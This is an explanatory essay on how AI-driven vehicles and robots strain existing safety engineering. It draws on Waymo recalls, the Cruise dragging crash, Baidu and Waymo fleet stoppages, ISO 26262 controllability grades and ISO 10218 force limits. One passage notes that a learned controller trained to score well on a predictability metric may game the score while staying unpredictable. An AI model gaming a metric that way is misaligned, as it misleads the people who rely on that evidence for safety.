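In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Human drivers who have never seen police hold back traffic this way generally still stay behind the patrol cars, because they assume the police have a reason.

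Another Waymo recall followed a collision at an intersection. The car had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that the cars' defect was failing to stay stopped for hand signals. People understand without being told that a signal to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, before filing the recall.

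Engineers can write down each of these norms, but only once they notice that it is missing. If hazards on public roads are as heavy-tailed as Koopman and Widen suspect, there will always be more to find. Training isn't needed to explain these cases, since a program written entirely by hand would lack the same norms unless someone had thought to include them.

### Updates that change old behaviour

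In conventional software, engineers can often change one function and check everything that uses it. A neural network uses the same numbers in many situations, so retraining it to handle one better can make it handle another worse. The school bus fault is the best-documented case of an update that made other behaviour worse, although here too the filing does not establish that retraining was the cause.

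The features that kept Waymo's cars out of the way of buses had been in the software for some time, but they did not cause this problem until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred.

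The safeguards that failed here were one-time approvals. A driving licence lasts for years because someone who has always stopped for school buses will almost certainly do so next month. Manufacturers certify a new car on similar reasoning, since its brakes and seat belts change only slowly with wear. Neither assumption holds for driving software that the company replaces every few weeks. Developers usually rerun old tests on every new release, which is called regression testing, but this only catches faults in behaviour that the tests cover.

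### The same mistake in every car

The seven cars that entered construction lanes on 18 May ran the same software. Suppose seven cars pass a lane closure and each has a 10 percent chance of entering it. On average 0.7 cars will enter, whoever is driving. If seven people are driving and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven cars enter is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If the cars run identical software and encounter nearly identical cones, that chance can approach one in ten. The errors then come in clusters, and a road crew that could cope with one stray car may not be able to cope with seven.

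Human drivers vary, so if one person misreads the cones, most others still heed them. Nobody designed this safeguard, and Waymo's cars lack at least some of it. How much is hard to estimate, because the filing doesn't give the number of cars that passed the same closure correctly.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. On 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, but it drove past the bus after four other vehicles had done so, and another followed it. Some of those drivers may well have copied one another.

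### Which failures come from training?

Most of these failures also occur in hand-written software, in people, or in both.

| Failure | In hand-written software | In human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | Yes, when no rule fits | Yes, but people can reason from other experience |
| Confident wrong label | Yes, though usually from a threshold that engineers can inspect | Yes, especially in the dark or when tired |
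| Goals in the wrong order | Yes, if engineers rank them badly | Yes, for example when in a hurry |
| Missing unwritten norm | Yes, very often | Seldom, except in a foreign country |
| Old behaviour lost overnight | Yes, after an update | Rarely, apart from drink, fatigue or illness |
| Same error in every copy | Yes | Partly, through shared habits and imitation |

Identical errors and sudden changes after an update come from replacing many drivers with one program. They would affect a fleet of driverless trains even if engineers had written every line of the control software. Computers do not, however, have the lapses in performance that fatigue causes in human drivers.

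Training mainly makes faults harder to locate and repairs harder to confirm. When engineers find a wrong threshold in a hand-written program, they can correct it and work out which cases the correction covers. If a trained model misses some closed lanes, they can add examples and retrain it, but they cannot tell from the model itself which closures it will still miss. They have to estimate this by testing, and the tests resemble the cases they already know about.

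### Can a recall repair the whole fleet?

However, a company can correct every copy of a faulty AI driver at once, which no one can do with human drivers. Waymo decided on its school bus correction on 30 October 2025 and had it in every affected car 18 days later. Because Waymo owns the cars, it did not have to persuade anyone to visit a garage. In the flood recall, it had an interim measure in place across the fleet on the day of the incident.

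Correcting human drivers' behaviour is slow and only partly effective. Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and drivers soon began receiving citations for illegally passing stopped buses. School Transportation News reports that violations by all drivers fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, a substantial decrease of roughly 30 to 40 percent. The district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November 2025. These totals can't be used to judge whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer around buses, because Waymo's cars make up a small part of Austin's traffic.

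The argument for recalls depends on the correction working. The early evidence on Waymo's school bus correction was ambiguous. Waymo told the district on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place, and a district memo of 20 November listed five further violations. But the NHTSA filing shows that the rollout only began on 5 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

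This explanation cannot account for later incidents. In the 12 January incident, nearly two months after the last car received the update, the Waymo car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car's software had handled the uncertainty correctly up to that point, but the human serving as the safeguard gave the wrong answer. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

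NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

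Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that period was also much longer. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix, and roughly eight months of school followed it. If nothing had improved and the cars met buses equally often, about 80 percent of the incidents would fall in the later period. If only just over half did, the monthly rate dropped to about a quarter of what it had been. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo has responded that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that draws on the agency's filing.

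Koopman is more critical in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, pointing out that the improvements Waymo claimed did not stop the incidents, and that a large improvement is easier to achieve from a very bad starting point. Violations did continue after the recall, though it probably reduced them. The recall may have removed the fault described in the filing while leaving other causes of illegal passing, such as a remote assistant's mistake.

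The record on construction zones is worse. After the six entries in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Seven cars then entered closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

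Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Rivers dates those entries to 9 November, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts an entry by three cars on Route 101 on 5 November, a day before the update. These may be separate events. Even if they are the same one, the other incidents in October and November came after the June repair.

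California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. None of the October and November entries caused a collision or an injury, but Waymo still had not finished a repair by the end of the month.

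For road workers, the same fault has returned at least twice. Each correction reached the whole fleet but did not cover the next closure. Waymo could argue that the incidents differ in detail, and a closed lane in what it called "unusual circumstances" may not be the problem its engineers fixed in June, but that distinction is unlikely to matter to road workers. Fleet-wide updates can also spread faults as easily as fixes. The August 2025 release spread the school bus problem through the fleet in about a month.

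Restricting where the cars could go did stop these hazards. An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, and a company can shrink that domain without understanding why the software fails. A car that stays off freeways cannot drive into a closed freeway lane. For floods, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risky times. Shrinking the domain removes the hazard, which is the top step of the safety hierarchy, and it works equally well with a trained controller, but it makes the service smaller.

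In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a measure of this kind, to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied or planned to. The January incident, in which the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, happened at about 7:55 on a Monday morning.

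## What takes the human's place when something goes wrong?

Keeping robotaxis off certain roads prevents some failures, but when others happen, something has to bring the car to safety. In an ordinary car that is mostly the driver's job. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, accounts for this in its rules for assigning safety grades (ASILs) to the car's electronics.

### The driver's share of the grade

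Engineers who follow ISO 26262 list the ways a system could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. They then score each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales, described in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). Severity (S) runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure (E) runs from E0 for situations that almost never arise to E4 for very frequent ones. Controllability (C) runs from C0 for situations that are controllable in general to C3 for those that are difficult or impossible to control, and engineers score it for an average driver in suitable condition with standard training.

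If none of the three scores is zero, the engineers add them. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B, and 7 means ASIL A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault in the steering electronics makes a car drift slowly towards the next lane. At motorway speed the drift could cause a fatal crash (S3), and the car is often on such roads (E4). Nearly all drivers would feel the drift and steer back, so controllability is C1. The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. If the fault instead pulled the wheel so sharply that many drivers could not correct it in time, controllability would be C3 and the sum would be 10, or ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures is 100 failures per billion hours at ASIL B and 10 at ASIL D, so the sharper fault has to be about ten times rarer.

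In a car without a driver, nobody corrects the slow drift. The people inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive, so controllability generally rises to C3, as Schildbach points out. The slow drift then becomes ASIL D as well, even though the fault itself is no worse, because the manufacturer can no longer count on a driver to correct it.

The grading method still works without a driver and gives conservative grades, but it loses information. When every fault is C3, the grade no longer distinguishes the slow drift from the violent swerve, although a backup computer might correct the drift easily and the swerve not at all. A higher grade also makes the fault rarer but doesn't specify what the car should do if it still happens. The grade covers only malfunctions, so it leaves out the kind of hazard that led to Waymo's recalls.

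### When the human rescue was an assumption

Engineers can also overestimate human operators. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, using a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

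Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. Partly for that reason, it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard rather than a "catastrophic" one. Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic hazard, so the higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The assumption about the pilots helped justify a less strict safety requirement, as a C1 rating does for a car.

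In 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not realistically tested its assumption that pilots would respond correctly if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight control software, wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement that lowers the nose, but not the sensor failure behind it. In the real aircraft, the failed sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. The crew of the first aircraft to crash had not read about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual.

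MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, used no machine learning and followed rules written by engineers. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly if it failed, but tested that assumption against an isolated fault, without the misleading symptoms that come with real ones. Removing the human operator removes a familiar source of error, but also the person who could step in when something goes wrong. The designers of a driverless car make a similar assumption about its backup system, and they can repeat Boeing's mistake if they test the backup only against isolated faults.

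### How good is the fallback?

A product's fallback is what it does when its main controller fails or leaves its operational design domain. The fallback tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop in a chosen place. Engineers commonly rank driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and at level 2 a person still drives with assistance. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) explains that at level 4, where robotaxis operate, the system has to handle the fallback itself within its design domain.

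*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to grade this ability. It divides controllability into whether the vehicle can hand over to a fallback in time and whether other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, although the paper presents their personal views.

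The first part, called "Transferability", is the ability to hand control to a backup. "Fallback capability" is a clearer name, because "transferability" could be confused with the separate question of whether a safeguard transfers from a human-operated product to an AI-operated one.

The deadline for the handover is the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. If the drifting car starts 0.8 metres from the lane line and moves sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it crosses the line after two seconds. For each demand on the fallback, Shinde and colleagues want an evidence record:

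*E* = {*o*, *f*, *s*, *m*, *τ*, *t*(detect), *t*(start), *t*(stop), *z*, *p*, CI}

The first five entries specify the conditions: the part of the design domain (*o*), the type of fault (*f*), the state of the scene (*s*), the kind of fallback manoeuvre (*m*) and the deadline (*τ*). The three times measure how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the minimal risk condition. The last entries are the place where it stopped (*z*), the estimated probability of success (*p*) and its confidence interval (CI). A manufacturer that reported 99 percent success would have to add, for example, that the figure applies to a steering fault on a dry road with a clear shoulder.

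The evidence then places the fallback in one of four classes.

| Class | How the fallback performs | Where the vehicle typically ends up |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Full backup takes over without interruption, consistently in time | A minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable but with reduced functions, usually in time | The shoulder or another safe place |
| T2 | Works only under some conditions | Stopped in its lane |
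| T3 | No fallback, or one that often fails or comes too late | An undefined or unsafe place |

The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, which guards against overestimating reliability from small samples. If a fallback succeeds in all of *n* independent tests, the lower bound on its success rate at 95 percent confidence is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. Fifty successes in a row therefore support a claimed success rate of only about 94 percent. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 successes without a failure for just one type of fault in one part of the design domain.

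Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that the design promises with the class that the evidence supports:

Δ*T* = *T*(achievable) − *T*(designed)

A higher class number means a weaker fallback, so a positive gap means the evidence falls short of the claim. Suppose a car has backup steering and brakes that should take it to the shoulder, which is T1. On a bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is one class, and the manufacturer would have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the car off such bridges. With a gap of two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the manufacturer changes the design or the domain. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because manufacturers would have to look for roads where the backup hardware has nowhere to take the car.

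The paper's treatment of time is less satisfactory. Its definition requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition or another safe state within the fault-tolerant interval. The drifting car has two seconds, but a car braking gently from 100 kilometres per hour, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, needs about nine seconds to stop. The backup steering has to take over within two seconds, but the stop can take longer. One of the paper's own sets of criteria compares the deadline only with the time the fallback starts, which makes more sense for such a fault.

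### What other road users can anticipate

Pedestrians and other drivers can also prevent a crash, if they can tell what the vehicle is about to do. Shinde and colleagues call this predictability and measure it by how unusual the vehicle's motion is compared with a model of expected driving, how clear its next move is, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves without an explanation. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 to P3.

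Clarity of intention has the neatest formula:

*S* = 1 − *H* / log *n*

Here *n* is the number of manoeuvres the vehicle might make next, and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an observer's beliefs about them. If going straight, turning and stopping all seem equally likely, *S* is 0. If the observer gives one a 90 percent chance and the other two 5 percent each, *S* is about 0.64. The intention also has to become clear early enough for people to respond. A pedestrian who must commit in four seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond has to know it within 2.5 seconds. The paper cites research in which motion was a more consistent cue to a vehicle's intentions than lights or sounds, so a lamp showing that the driver is automated is unlikely to be enough.

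The two parts can conflict. After an internal fault, a car may stop fastest by braking hard in its lane, but the driver behind sees no reason for it. The paper excuses abrupt motion when there is an observable or validated explanation, such as a pedestrian stepping out. It doesn't settle whether a computer fault invisible from outside the car should count as such an explanation.

The paper combines the parts by taking the fallback class, adding one for P2 or two for P3, and capping the result at 3. A vehicle rated T1 and P2 would get C2. Adding the drifting car's S3 and E4 gives 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. A car with no driver would otherwise get ASIL D.

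It is not entirely clear whether the lower grade should count. Shinde and colleagues use the combined score to calculate the ASIL, but they also insist that it supplements the official rating without relaxing it. They forbid counting the same fallback twice, once to lower the grade and again as the measure that satisfies it, unless the fallback's availability is part of the system's definition. It would be safer to leave controllability at C3 and make the fallback class a separate requirement, because a lower ASIL could permit less reliable electronics on the basis of a fallback that nobody has tested enough.

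No experiments have tested this proposal yet. The thresholds between classes need calibration for each kind of vehicle and situation, the rule that combines the two parts is only an illustration, and the models of what observers expect still need checking against real people. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also warn that if developers reward a learned controller in training for a good predictability score, that score is no longer independent evidence that people can predict the controller. The controller may have learned to score well while leaving pedestrians just as uncertain, so someone has to test its behaviour separately.

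### Is stopping still the safe state?

The idea of a minimal risk condition assumes that the vehicle has some safe state. For older car electronics, such a state was usually simple to reach. When stability control detects its own fault, it can switch off, and the driver continues in a slightly less capable car. According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 tacitly relied on this. If an automated driving system switched off at speed, nobody would be driving, so enough of it has to keep working after a fault to steer and brake.

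The next decision is where to stop. Let *a* be the risk per minute of standing in a traffic lane, *b* the smaller risk per minute of standing at the roadside, and *m* the risk of driving from one to the other. If it takes *t* minutes for someone to collect the car, moving is safer when

*m* + *bt* < *at*, or *t* > *m* / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that moving the car carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and that staying in the lane adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute compared with the roadside. Moving is the better choice if recovery takes longer than ten minutes. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the right choice depends on how soon help arrives and how well the car can detect what is around it. If there may be a person under the car, *m* is very high and the car should stay where it is.

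### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco got this choice wrong on 2 October 2023. At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against the signal, throwing her into the path of the robotaxi, which was in the next lane and had no passengers. Cruise commissioned two investigations, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from Exponent, and later filed both with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

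Exponent found that the robotaxi hit the woman at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped about 1.8 seconds after first contact. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her underneath.

This second movement was the fallback. After a serious frontal collision, the software should have made an emergency stop and kept the car in place. But just before the impact, the woman was so close that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected little of her except a raised leg. The software registered her as beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already there, but because of a map error, the software did not recognize the spot as a stopping place.

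The car stopped again because the woman's body was resisting its movement. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, that the robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout.

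Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Under ISO 26262, nothing had malfunctioned, so even a perfect ASIL D system could have behaved this way. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. It thought the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, though. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane.

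Cruise ranked its cars' "degraded states" on a five-level scale by how much driving ability the car had left. At the third level, the car could still pull over to the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. A car in better condition would generally travel further before it stopped. After the collision, the car was in good condition, but its model of the scene was wrong. Before moving the car, a fallback needs some measure of how accurate that model is, as well as a check on the equipment.

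The evidence record that Shinde and colleagues propose would capture this only if the testers chose the right scenes. The record has an entry for where the vehicle stopped, and the outermost lane would have looked acceptable. It has no separate entry for harm done before the stop, so the definition of success would have to account for that harm.

Koopman objects to the term "minimal risk condition". In the standard vocabulary for driving automation, it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and nobody has to show that the risk is minimal. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for a remote assistant, and that it not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. In this crash, remote assistants connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

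A designer might not want the car to wait because a stopped car can block traffic. Stranded Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for this earlier in 2023, and Koopman suspects that the pressure influenced the decision to clear the lane so quickly, though the investigations don't establish that. Any operator faces the same trade-off, and a rule that punishes every blocked lane would push designers towards having the car move even in the rare case when waiting matters most.

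Koopman also argues that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. This seems very likely, since almost anyone would have felt the wheel go over her. A supervisor would have been much less reliable at preventing the first impact, because supervisors can be distracted, as the one in the Tempe crash was.

A driver also has duties besides driving after a crash, such as calling an ambulance and telling the fire crew what happened. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the city's emergency dispatchers. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. The firefighters then had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote assistants to keep the car still.

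### When many cars stop at once

A human-driven car that breaks down on a busy road endangers perhaps a few dozen people. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that police found no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis.

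Police blamed a system failure, and Caixin Global (2026) describes the stops as a safety response triggered by the suspected failure. If so, each car may have carried out its fallback as its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses something it needs to drive, but a hundred cars stopping together can close a city's roads, and those on an expressway have no good place to stop.

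A shared fallback can also be overloaded. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. According to Waymo (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

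If each of 1,000 driverless cars asks for remote help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests keep about eight assistants busy. If a blackout raises the rate to ten an hour, the company needs more than 80 assistants, and a backlog forms if it has fewer. Human-driven cars avoid this problem because each one has a driver who can judge what to do at a junction where the lights are out. A company that relies on remote help has to decide in advance how many assistants to employ for a day that may come once in several years.

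The blackout also weakened the connection when the cars needed it most. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. A backup gives little protection if it fails for the same reason as the main system. Engineers look for such shared causes inside a vehicle, for example by giving the second brake circuit its own power supply. For a robotaxi fleet, they would have to extend this search to the mobile network, the data centre and the staff.

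Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in waves, and that it later prepared a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. The update should reduce unnecessary requests, but it did not prevent a different jam half a year later. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reports no injuries. A stopped electric car is stable only while its battery lasts, because without power it cannot move out of the way.

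Removing cars before trouble starts may work better. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused service around 11 a.m. The Machine Record, an incident registry, lists one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another that was disabled (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). That is far fewer than in July, but a storm forecast gives more warning than a power cut, and the registry may not include every affected car.

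Human drivers also get stuck in traffic jams and blackouts, and some run out of fuel, but they can follow a firefighter's hand signals, squeeze onto the pavement or agree with the next driver about who will reverse first. During the blackout, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and assistants treat each car separately.

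After the July jam, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Such a standard would have to limit how many cars may be stationary in one area and how long the company may take to move them. ISO 26262 and the proposal by Shinde and colleagues would have manufacturers test the fallback of one car at a time, which cannot show whether a fleet would meet either limit.

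## Do guards, interlocks and emergency stops still protect people?

Most factory machines are harmless once they stop moving, unlike a robotaxi, which can endanger the people behind it when it stops. Factory safeguards therefore either keep people away from moving parts or stop the parts when someone comes close. Many of these safeguards act directly on the machine, so they should protect people just as well when an AI system runs it. Others rely on something about the human operator, sometimes in a way that is easy to miss.

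### Safeguards that act on the machine

A fence built beyond a robot arm's full reach keeps people out of the arm's way, whether the arm repeats a programmed path or follows commands from a neural network. To save floor space, engineers may put the fence closer if the program never swings the arm that far. With a learned controller, the arm may move in ways nobody expected, so a closer fence is only safe if the arm also has a mechanical stop or a separately enforced limit on its range.

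A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something breaks a beam. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before the person gets there. At a minimum, the distance is

*d* = *vt*

where *v* is the person's speed and *t* is the time the machine takes to stop. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a machine that stops in half a second, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away. An AI operator doesn't affect the beams, but it may affect *t*. A faster arm, or one with a heavier load, takes longer to stop. If a learned controller exceeds the speeds and loads that engineers measured, the curtain is too close.

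An interlocked door stops the machine when someone opens it, whether a person or an AI system is operating it. The interlock protects people less well at restart, because a worker may still be inside when a colleague closes the door. The colleague should look into the cell before pressing reset, but nobody does this check if the AI system can reset the machine itself. Only a person who can see the whole cell should be able to reset the machine, unless sensors can confirm that the cell is empty.

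Engineers can also limit a machine's speed or force. Such a limit holds for any operator if a separate circuit or program enforces it, but not if it is only an instruction to the AI system or a setting that the system can change.

### Safeguards that rely on a person's hands

A two-hand control on a press protects the operator by keeping both hands on the buttons and out of the die. It does not protect people when a humanoid robot runs the press, even if the robot holds down both buttons with its own hands, because a person may still have their fingers in the die.

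A hold-to-run switch keeps a machine moving only while someone presses it. Technicians who work inside a robot's fence often carry a stricter version, called an enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is half pressed, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because frightened people tend to do one or the other. An AI system has neither reaction and could send the "half pressed" signal indefinitely. The switch still protects technicians, but only if they hold it themselves and it overrides the AI system.

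An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. That person has usually been the operator, who stood at the machine and had good reason to act quickly to avoid being hurt. When an AI operates the machine, anyone nearby can still stop it with the button, but there may be nobody nearby. An unattended machine that people can approach needs sensors that stop it automatically, with the button as a backup.

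### How hard may a robot touch someone?

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that combine robots with tools, fences and controls. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists perimeter guards, restart interlocks, speed limits and emergency stops among Part 2's subjects.

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the old edition required the same reliability for nearly all safety functions. The new one gives each function a default performance level (PL), on a scale from a to e similar to the safety integrity levels. By default, a protective stop, which a light curtain or an interlock triggers, must meet PL d, while an emergency stop must meet only PL c. The lower requirement makes sense if the emergency stop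 button is a backup, since even a perfectly reliable button does nothing until someone presses it. The standard also requires a reduced speed setting of at most 250 millimetres per second.

The standard allows three ways for robots to work next to people without a fence. A person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can keep its distance by slowing or stopping as people approach, or the robot can limit its power and force so that a collision injures no one. The third method allows contact, so it needs a limit on how hard the robot may touch someone.

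Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits mainly to University of Mainz researchers, who pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These limits apply when a robot clamps a body part against something. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice as much force, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice that for clamping.

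The force limit then has to become a speed limit. The standard treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the person's flesh. If the robot's effective mass is *m*ᵣ and that of the body part is *m*ₕ, the energy that goes into the spring is ½*μv*², with

*μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the robot may hit someone:

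*v*(max) = *F*(max) / √(*μk*)

Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms might hit a person's torso, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the contact force must not exceed 280 newtons, the reduced mass *μ* is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. If a heavy load doubles the arm's effective mass, the permitted speed drops to about 0.48 metres per second.

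This kind of limit transfers well because it depends on the body that the robot hits, not on who or what chose the movement, but it is less exact than the formula suggests. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains the rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. But in the experiments behind *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the standard's limits. People reached the most pain they could bear only above the limits, and even then very few were bruised. A robot that keeps to the limits may therefore hurt a healthy adult slightly but is unlikely to cause an injury. Children and frail older people may need lower limits, because the Mainz measurements came only from healthy adults.

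### One robot, many tasks

Under the 2025 edition, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot by itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that an application means a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job. The tool can matter more than the arm. A push of 100 newtons from a padded gripper with 10 square centimetres of contact produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through a knife edge with 0.05 square centimetres of contact produces 2,000. According to *A Statistical Model*, the rules allow no sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot.

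A general-purpose robot may change tasks and tools many times a day. Its controller is often a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Its hands can hold knives, kettles and drills made for people. Someone who asks it to clear the table doesn't specify which objects it will pick up. In a factory, an engineer would assess each tool before the robot used it, but in a kitchen, the person standing next to the robot may be the first to learn that it has picked up a bread knife.

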